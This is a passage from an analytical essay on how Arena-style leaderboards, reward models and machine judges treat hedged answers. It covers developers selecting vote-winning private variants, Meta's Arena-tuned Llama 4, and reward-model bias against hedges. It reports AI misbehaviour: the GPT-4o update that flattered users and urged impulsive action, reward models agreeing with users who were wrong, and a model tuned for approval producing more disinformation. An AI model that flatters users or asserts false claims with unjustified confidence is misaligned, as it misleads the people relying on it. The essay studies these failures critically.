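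| Model | Average confidence | Share right | Average of confidence × right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, hedges the right claims | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Z, hedges the wrong claims | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| F, never hedges | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

X and Z have the same average confidence and the same accuracy, and only the interaction separates them.

Knowing which answers are right also prevents analysts from confusing a preference for accuracy with a bias towards confidence. Suppose voters ignore tone, always choose a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise pick at random. One model makes a claim with 80% confidence, another makes a different claim with 40% confidence, and both are well calibrated. The confident answer is the only right one 48% of the time, and the other is the only right one 8% of the time. With the remaining 44% split evenly, the confident answer wins 70% of the votes.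 A regression without data on correctness would attribute this lead to tone and remove credit that the model had earned by being right more often.

Even with known answers, fitting the interaction to votes would not produce a fair score, because the coefficients would describe how voters treat confidence, and most voters don't know whether an answer is right. In the earlier bridge example, with one informed voter in five, the flat answer wins 62% of the votes when the engineer's name is right and 52% when it is wrong. The coefficients would therefore reward confidence in false claims too, though less than in true ones.

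Copying style control would also not be enough to reward calibration. Operators leave its added terms out of the final scores because those terms represent influences they want to remove. If they also left out terms for correctness, they would remove credit for being right. They would have to remove the effect of voters' taste for confidence and then add their own credit for calibration, whose size the votes cannot determine.

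The form of that credit also matters. Suppose the operators add a claim's stated confidence to the score if the claim is right and subtract it if it is wrong. X then averages 0.20 over ten claims and Z only 0.04, which ranks them correctly. But F, which never hedges, also averages 0.20. Under this rule, a model gains by claiming certainty whenever a claim is more likely right than wrong. For honest confidence to be the best policy, the penalty for errors must grow faster than the stated confidence, as it does under a proper scoring rule.

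### Is confidence style or substance?

Style control is easiest to justify for features that can change without changing what an answer claims. A list can become a paragraph and still give the same advice. But stated confidence is part of an answer's substance. Removing "probably" from "The bridge probably opened in 1889" makes the claim stronger, and a reader relying on the date may have good reason to act differently.

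How a model states its confidence can still be a matter of style. "I'd put this at 70%" and "Great question! I'm about 70% sure" express the same degree of doubt, and a leaderboard could reasonably remove any advantage the friendlier version gains. It could do the same for an authoritative tone that adds no information. But ordinary language mixes tone with content, so a label such as "assertive" covers both. In *Feedback Forensics*, even the researchers often disagreed about which of two answers was more confident. Labelling errors would usually make the estimated effect too small and leave part of the bias in the scores.

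LMSYS accepts that choosing what to control for is partly a matter of interpretation. If controlling for length is the wrong choice, some thorough models lose credit. The same mistake with confidence would penalize models for well-founded certainty and reward them for hedging known facts.

### Checking the claims instead

In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that directly takes accuracy into account. Arena draws a random sample of battles, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and uses a system of AI search agents to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the "factuality" comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. The ranking weights this result at 25% and human votes at 75%. Users have to switch it on.

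Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the new factuality ranking and style control both address the worry that people will choose an answer full of errors because of how it is presented. Style control estimates how much presentation influences people's choices, and the factuality check looks for the errors.

The text sample covered about 130,000 battles and more than 1.3 million claims, of which 87% were true. Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their preference scores, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. This supports the second premise, that voters often miss errors, but doesn't prove it, because voters may notice an error in one of several claims and still find the answer more useful.

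Arena says this part of the score is meant to capture "the harm of confident misstatements", but the method it describes measures whether claims are true, not how sure they sound. In the bridge example, both answers name the same engineer, so they would presumably tie on factuality. If the flat answer wins 59% of the votes, its combined share is 0.75 × 59% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 57%. Its lead shrinks from 63 to 47 points only because the tie is averaged in with the votes, and it would shrink by the same amount if the hedge were unjustified.

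When only one of two answers makes checkable claims, the factuality comparison is a tie if the claims are true and a loss for that answer if they are false. A model therefore can't lose this comparison by saying "I don't know", so Arena relies on the votes to stop models from always abstaining.

The votes may discourage abstaining too effectively. In the Arena battles that Findeis and colleagues studied, the other answer beat a refusal about 87% of the time. Suppose voters treated "I don't know" the same way, and the ranking gave votes a 75% weight and factuality 25%. Even a guess that was always false would then win a combined share of 0.75 × 87%, or 65%. Many of those refusals were probably based on policy, and voters may be kinder to an honest admission of ignorance. But as long as the false guess wins more than two-thirds of the votes, a 25% weight on factuality is too small to make abstaining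 the better choice.

Arena's audit provides the correctness data that the regression with an interaction term needs. To use it for calibration, Arena would also have to record how sure each answer sounded about each claim and decide how heavily to penalize a confident error.

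## How developers tune models to a leaderboard

The fourth premise of the charge is that developers build models to suit the votes. Critics use the word "gaming" for several practices, and not all of them would make models more confident. A developer can test many private versions of a model and publish the one with the highest score, which rewards luck if the versions are equally good. A developer can also build a version with traits voters like. People can also rig the votes, which LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* treats as a standing security concern. Rigging helps whichever model the rigger favours, confident or not.

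### The luckiest of many variants

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good and equally confident variants. Their scores will still differ because of random error. Each variant has a 97.5% chance of scoring less than 1.96 standard errors above its true level, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.975^27, or about 50%. The best score is therefore at least 1.96 standard errors too high about half the time, and it is 2.0 standard errors too high on average.

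When battles are even, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The table shows how far, on average, the best variant's score exceeds its true level.

| Equally good variants | Excess in standard errors | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 3,000 each, then 27,000 more for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 0.4 points |
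| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 1.4 |

The last column assumes that the operators pool old and new votes. The new votes don't have this bias because the developer picked the winner before anyone cast them.

In the first week of September 2026, the top ten models in Arena's overall ranking were within about 15 points of one another, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the leaderboard. An extra 13 points could move a new model most of the way from tenth place to first. But the leader already had 27,189 votes, and with that many votes such a gain would shrink to little more than a point.

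This kind of luck can't make models more confident. If all 27 variants sound equally sure, so does the winner.

### When the variants differ

In practice, developers test variants that differ. Arena explains in its FAQ that AI companies try many variations before a release "to find the best one". Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ points and each measured score has a standard error of σ. The best of 27 will then beat the average variant by about

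2 × √(τ² + σ²)

points, and the share of that lead that is real is τ² / (τ² + σ²). If τ is 20 and each variant gets 1,000 votes, the winner leads by about 46 points, of which 35 are real and 11 are luck.

A "real" difference between variants means only that voters like the winner more. Suppose two variants have the same factual knowledge, but one leaves out its hedges. In an earlier example, the unhedged variant gained about 16 points across a realistic mix of prompts. With 1,000 votes on each variant, the developer would pick the unhedged one about 85% of the time, and with 3,000 votes on each, 96% of the time. More votes reduce the role of luck, which also makes selection for confident wording more reliable.

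### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on data covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. In battles collected from Arena between January and March 2025, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. They found none from academic labs. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose that Cohere's experience there prompted the study.

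"The Leaderboard Illusion" accuses Arena of an unstated policy that let a few favoured developers test many variants and withdraw the weaker ones. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024. The policy that LMSYS (2024) published did allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. But it did not spell out that a developer could test dozens of variants at once, and Arena's reply promised that a future version would explicitly allow multiple variants.

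Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including vision models, which was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere learned of the practice only after asking Arena's organisers about it in November 2024, and that its private tests on the main leaderboard were experiments for their paper. Both accounts can be true, because a rule that applies to everyone still favours the developers who know about it.

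Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with just over 400 public models.

### How many points private testing adds

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from choosing the best of many model variants. Their paper estimates it at about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary of the findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objected that the original graph was unrelated to its data because the researchers had chosen the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer would gain about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

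Arena's estimate is close to the 14 points in the table above. The simulated gains are too large to come from luck alone, so they are possible only if voters like some variants much more than others. Luck would make the best of 10 equal variants score 100 points too high only if each had about 30 votes, and the best of 20 score 50 points too high only if each had about 170. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes per variant.

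Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the real leaderboard without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, since 17 points is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, but the criticism is that a developer can keep the luckier score. With two copies and this many votes, doing so would add about 6 points on average.

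The researchers then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer one variant to the other. Arena considers this a legitimate benefit of testing, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument holds only to the extent that voters prefer the better model. If they preferred a variant because it omitted justified hedges, the test helped its developer choose the worse model.

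### Arena conversations as training data

Some developers get far more conversation data from Arena than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that an open-model share of about 9% left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share at 40.9%. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total.

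The gap arose partly because some models appeared more often than others. On its busiest day, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. Developers that ran their own models also saw every prompt those models received, while developers that used another company's servers could request only 20% of the data on their models.

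Old prompts help predict new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the benefit of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. For each ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o chose between the version's answer and one from Llama 3.1 8B.

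| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Arena rejected the claim that this showed a 112% gain on its leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a machine judge. The objection is sound, since the experiment collected no human votes. Such a rise in human votes would be worth about 200 points in Arena score. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. However, that correlation comes from comparing existing models, and training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate with a machine judge more than with human voters.

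The MMLU scores suggest that the models' wins did not come from learning more facts. The models may have become better at following instructions, or learned to write in a way that GPT-4o prefers. Singh and colleagues did not report whether the answers became longer or more confident, so the experiment doesn't show that Arena data discourages hedging.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case of a model built for leaderboard voters is a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced Maverick in April 2025, advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 that belonged to "an experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick received a different model.

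According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told the press that its Llama 4 entry on LMArena was a version optimised for chat and that the company experimented with many variants. The article notes that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". In the statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena still said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

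Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

LMArena published the Arena version's battles, so outsiders could measure how it differed from the public version. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and used their strength metric to compare the two sets of answers. In this comparison, a trait's strength is the share of pairs in which the Arena version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the public version did.

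| Trait | Arena version compared with public version |
|---|---|
| Length | +0.97 |
| Bold and italic text | +0.96 |
| Enthusiastic tone | +0.95 |
| Active engagement with the user | +0.95 |
| Formal language | −0.37 |
| Following the requested format | −0.14 |
| Avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty | −0.03 |

The version Meta tuned for Arena gave the longer answer in at least 97% of pairs. It also followed users' formatting requests less strictly, which made it slightly less useful. But it acknowledged uncertainty almost as often as the public version, with a net difference of only three pairs in a hundred.

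A developer seeking votes had good reason to work on style first. By a rough calculation from the 2024 Arena votes described earlier, admitting uncertainty was associated with a deficit of at most about 17 points, and greater length with an advantage of about 56. Meta could therefore gain far more by making answers longer than by removing admissions of doubt.

This case is evidence against the idea that tuning for votes must remove expressions of uncertainty, but the evidence is limited in two ways. If the public version rarely admitted uncertainty, there was little to remove. Also, confident statements are not among the five largest increases or the five largest decreases that Findeis and colleagues list, so the change in that trait could be anywhere from −0.03 to +0.94. The Arena version may have sounded much more confident while admitting its limits about as often as before.

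### What Arena has changed since

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current policy set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena still shares these results only with the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants if the site has capacity |
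| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| Choose models for battles in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for the integrity of the ranking and users' experience |
| Disclose which models Arena retires | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has dealt with lucky scores differently. In its reply to the paper, it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under a broader rule introduced in September 2025, Arena labels the score of any model tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes after its release, although the policy doesn't specify a number. This is a reasonable remedy for luck, since new votes steadily dilute it, but it doesn't help when a variant won because voters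 like its tone, since new voters will probably like it too.

Arena has also closed the loophole that Meta used. A developer that wants a score before a model's public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and must release the model within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can run a new test. Developers can still tune the public model to win votes. The rule keeps the leaderboard accurate about the product, but a developer that wants the higher score must now give all its users the vote-winning style.

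In a smaller change, Arena removed a sentence from its April 2026 policy that let developers choose the system prompt for public models. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. If Arena has ended the practice, developers have lost an easy way to change a model's tone for voters without any training. In the AlpacaEval experiment, a single instruction of this kind greatly changed a model's win rate.

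### Do developers still optimise for Arena?

Developers still use Arena's feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard, and Arena says its paid evaluations help customers "shape and improve their future products". A lab could use these evaluations to fix factual errors or to imitate the style of winning answers, so the sales figures don't show which traits developers are pursuing.

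Between October 2025 and March 2026, Arena added five dated versions of a model called "amazon-nova-experimental-chat" to the text leaderboard. It also added three dated previews of Baidu's Ernie 5.0 in the ten weeks before it added another version without the "preview" label in January. Repeated tuning against the votes would produce this pattern, but so would a company's habit of updating its models often.

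If all developers were tuning hard to the same votes, their models should also be growing more alike. Findeis and colleagues compared successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models, including several from 2026. The three families had converged in how often they complimented the user, but still differed noticeably in their use of bold and italics. This difference in formatting is weak evidence against uniform tuning, because style control has reduced the reward for formatting and developers may have stopped tuning for it.

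Style control may also have changed which traits are worth tuning. A model that won votes through length and bold text, as the experimental Maverick apparently did, would lose much of that advantage in the corrected ranking, but one that won them through a more confident tone would keep most of it. No public evidence shows that developers have responded by making their models sound surer. Arena could check for this by comparing the private variants that developers released with those they withdrew. If the released variants consistently hedge less at the same accuracy, developers are selecting against justified doubt, even if they don't intend to.

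## Reward models and machine judges: how the preference enters training

A developer who picks the best-liked of several variants is choosing among existing models, but training on preferences changes how a model writes. If the people who compare answers slightly favour unhedged ones, training on their choices can turn that preference into a strong tendency in the model, without anyone deciding that it should hedge less.

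### From votes to rewards

Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers first train a reward model to predict them. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It learns from pairs in which someone chose one answer and rejected the other. In the standard method, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, set out, each pair adds a penalty of

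−log [1 / (1 + e^(reward of rejected answer − reward of chosen answer))]

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that the strength now belongs to a single answer instead of a chat model. In the first bridge example, the flat answer won 59% of the votes, so the penalty is smallest when its reward is higher than the other answer's by log(0.59/0.41), or 0.36.

The developer next trains the chat model to earn high rewards, with a second term that holds it close to its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where such training ends if it runs to completion:

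new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

β sets how strongly the second term keeps the model close to its original behavior. For two answers that differ only in a hedge, training multiplies the odds of the unhedged one by e^(reward gap / β). The table shows the result for a model that originally hedged half the time.

| Voters who prefer the flat answer | Reward gap | Flat answers after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
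|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 59% | 97% | 99.9% |

When β is 1, the model gives flat answers exactly as often as voters prefer them. With a smaller β, the model gives flat answers almost every time, even if only a slight majority of voters prefers them. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in their training run.

The amplification also removes hedges that readers need. Model X hedged five claims at 80% confidence and five at 40%. When one voter in five was informed, the unhedged versions won 60% of the votes in the first group and 56% in the second. At β = 0.1, a model that started by hedging half the claims in each group would end up stating about 98% of the first group and 92% of the second without a hedge, although most claims in the second group are false.

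The effect in real training can be larger or smaller than these figures. Training usually stops early, which weakens the effect, and a reward model may underestimate or overestimate the gap. The scale of the rewards also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers, but the same formula describes what that training leads to.

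### How reward models score hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against hedging in preference data and in a reward model trained on them. Across four datasets, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure it's", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore preferred plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty.

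The raters disliked hedging only slightly, and some of that dislike may have been justified, because the comparison did not control for accuracy. One of the four datasets was also synthetic. The reward model's scores showed a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with responses that opened in different ways. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. If these scores are Bradley-Terry strengths, a plain statement would be preferred to a hedge more than 99% of the time, whereas the raters had chosen hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The test responses were little more than opening phrases such as "I think it's", so the gap may be smaller for full answers.

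Leng and colleagues made two copies of each answer in a test set for reward models, then added a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when the test set marked the answer as worse.

Newer reward models have the same fault, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found. They tested five, including the leader of a public ranking of reward models, on questions with known answers. To some answers they added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model that knows the subject should then rank the answers in this order:

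correct and flat ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and flat

All five models scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Wrong answers are the fairest test here, since a hedge on a correct answer may be unnecessary. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer also fell, by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for flat ones, took the difference as a "hedging" direction, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. Each model then scored flat answers higher on questions it got right and hedged answers higher on questions it got wrong. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The models evidently already had the information needed to score hedges sensibly,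 but a general penalty on hedging had outweighed it.

The same method did not work for reducing agreement with users who were wrong, because subtracting a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. According to Fein and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models often scored agreement above correctness. Fein and colleagues repeated the test using only questions each reward model could answer correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

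### How much of the bias reaches chat models

A biased reward model matters only if the chat model learns the bias. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after preference training. The earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the later ones expressed certainty more often. Such comparisons can't show which part of the training caused the change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same problem in research on flattery, where most of the evidence is observational and the effects of the reward are hard to separate from those of the training algorithm.

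Leng and colleagues took two models that had received no preference training, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained each against an ordinary reward model. Accuracy generally rose, but calibration got worse. They then trained the reward model to favour high stated confidence on preferred answers and low stated confidence on rejected ones. With the same prompts, this modified reward model produced better-calibrated chat models than the ordinary one. The ordinary reward model's bias therefore caused at least part of the overconfidence. However, the experiment measured numerical confidence scores requested in the prompt, which few ordinary chats contain.

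Training against a reward model that marks down hedges does not always raise a chat model's stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against one of the reward models in which Fein and colleagues had found this bias, and the chat model's stated confidence did not rise. One likely reason is that Meta had already post-trained the chat model, which may have made it overconfident before this experiment.

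Confidence did rise when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length by subtracting 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident. Its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell, while its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure moving from one rewarded feature to another. A simpler cause may have contributed, since caveats make an answer longer and the penalty therefore lowers its reward.

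A developer who trains a model to match a style-controlled ranking has less to gain from long answers, but the experiment shows that training against length can raise confidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect.

### Causes of overconfidence other than votes

Preferences are only one part of post-training, which usually begins with examples of good answers for the model to imitate and also teaches it to take part in a conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) isolated the effect of the chat format, the hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. They tested six open models on multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities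 it assigned to the options.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| After post-training, without the chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| After post-training, with the chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training as a whole tripled the calibration error, and the chat format added a little more. The increase varied greatly between models. The error rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Such differences between developers' models would be surprising if voters' taste were the whole explanation. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from preferences and how much from the imitation stage.

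The researchers then showed the models possible answers and asked how confident they were in each. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The confidence they gave to four mutually exclusive options added up to between 198% and 315%, when it should have been 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a gap of 8 to 22 points.

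This is the opposite of what flattery would produce, because a flattering model should be surer of the user's answers than of its own. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking for a confidence rating, reduced the calibration error without retraining.

Training on questions with answer keys may be another cause. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The researchers told the models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 25, a model should answer only when it is more than 96% sure. The models almost never abstained, even when a wrong answer lost 100 points. As the penalty rose, they soon scored worse than if they had always abstained. The test involved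 no voters, and the researchers blame post-training that teaches fluent reasoning without a reliable way to admit uncertainty.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case of user approval changing a released product, an update to GPT-4o led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

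OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

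User approval also helped the update pass its final tests. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, usage and choices in side-by-side comparisons, which are much like Arena votes. The update did well with these users, though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, and it released the update because users seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over problems such as hallucination and deception even when user tests look good.

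The episode supports the claim that approval can shape a model in ways its developer did not intend, but it is weaker evidence about hedging. The ratings were of single answers rather than pairs, the fault was flattery, and OpenAI's explanation, which it called an early assessment, was that several changes had combined. The update was also unusually easy to notice because users complain when a model praises everything they say. Most would have no reason to complain if it dropped a justified "probably".

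### Machine judges and hedged answers

Developers increasingly replace human raters with machine judges, both to rank models and to label the preference data used to train them. A judge's bias against hedging can therefore enter training without any human vote.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how five judges responded when hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" were added to answers without changing the facts. In one test, the judge used a reference answer to decide whether a model's answer to a question was right. In the other, it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same instruction. In the table, the first pair of columns shows the share of GPT-4's correct answers that the judge accepted, and the second pair shows how often it chose the correct answer over an unhedged wrong one.

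| Judge | Correct answers accepted, no hedge | Accepted, hedged | Correct answer chosen, no hedge | Chosen, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Even when given the correct answer, GPT-4o rejected many hedged answers that it had accepted without the hedge. Adding expressions of certainty also lowered acceptance, but by less, which matches the pattern Zhou and colleagues found in reward data.

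The researchers also had Llama-3-70B compare a stronger GPT model with a weaker one. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. On Arena's scale, that drop would turn a 60-point lead into a 212-point deficit.

Nine people did the first test on a sample of 100 answers. Their verdicts were right 87.3% of the time when the answers had no hedges and 87.0% when they did. This is good evidence that the judges treat hedges differently from people who know the answer and only have to judge whether a claim is correct. Arena voters usually have no reference answer, and the site asks them which answer is better, so they may well dislike hedges as much as the judges do.

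Later tests have given mixed results. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama models graded answers to job-interview questions, and the smaller model gave a 1 to an applicant who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively". But "I try to" expresses modesty more than doubt, and the answer was also vague, which was the reason for the score in the model's output.

In tasks with images, machine judges can favor hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used dataset in which GPT-4V had rated answers about pictures. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, and "appears to be" and its variants were 1.85 times as common. Such phrases suit descriptions of pictures, where much is open to interpretation. But a preference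 for hedged style is no more useful than a preference for unhedged style unless the preferred answers are also more accurate.

Training a model to please a machine audience can also make it produce more false statements. The Batch's *Agents Go Shopping, Intelligence Redefined, Better Text in Pictures* describes an experiment by Batu El and James Zou, who trained a small Qwen model to write social media posts, sales pitches and campaign statements that won the approval of 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini. The trained model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the original's, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Its sales pitches won only 50.5%, yet the share misrepresenting the product rose from 0.91% to 1.27%. The prompts had told the model to stay faithful to its sources. Another language model counted the false statements, so the exact rates are uncertain.

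### Agreement with human rankings and with accuracy

People usually defend machine judges by pointing out that their rankings agree with human rankings. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) had eight judges each assess about 25,000 Arena battles among 55 models. The rank correlation with the human leaderboard was 0.87 to 0.98, but agreement on single battles was low, with a kappa of 0.15 to 0.23. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they picked the same one 72% to 78% of the time.

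The judges also exaggerated the distance between strong and weak models, and their scores differed from the human scores by 28 to 63 points on average. Much of this came from treating a narrow preference as a full win. When Kargi and Salinas converted each judge's score difference into a probability of winning, they could cut the average error to 17.9 points.

A high correlation between rankings is little evidence of how a judge treats hedges. If all models hedge about equally often, a judge can penalize every hedge and still rank the models correctly. But if a developer used that judge's verdicts for training, the model would learn to stop hedging. The judges in this experiment graded answers on six criteria, including factuality and clarity, but none covered whether an answer's confidence was justified.

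Remeli and Hardt offer a stronger defence of pairwise comparison in *Correct Looks Better*. They took five benchmarks with known answers, had five machine judges compare models' answers in pairs, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The rankings closely matched those based on accuracy, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Correcting for style hardly changed the rankings. These results are good evidence against the claim that pairwise preferences measure only style, at least when the judges are machines and the questions have definite answers.

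Pairwise judging can rank models well by accuracy without rewarding calibration. In about 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and there the judges relied on superficial features. Repetitive text, for example, cut an answer's chance of winning from 81% to 29%, but the effect disappeared when only one answer was right. A flat claim and a hedged version of the same claim are always both right or both wrong, so superficial features decide between them, and the judges can penalise the model that expresses doubt.

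### Rewards for calibration

Training can also improve calibration if the reward asks for it. Leng and colleagues' repaired reward model is one example. They also tried a method that leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

new reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

The reward on the right-hand side is for the answer without its confidence score. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points if the answer scores one point above the recent average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below. Both methods reduced calibration error across six datasets, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On one set of mathematics problems, the repaired reward model reduced the error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7.

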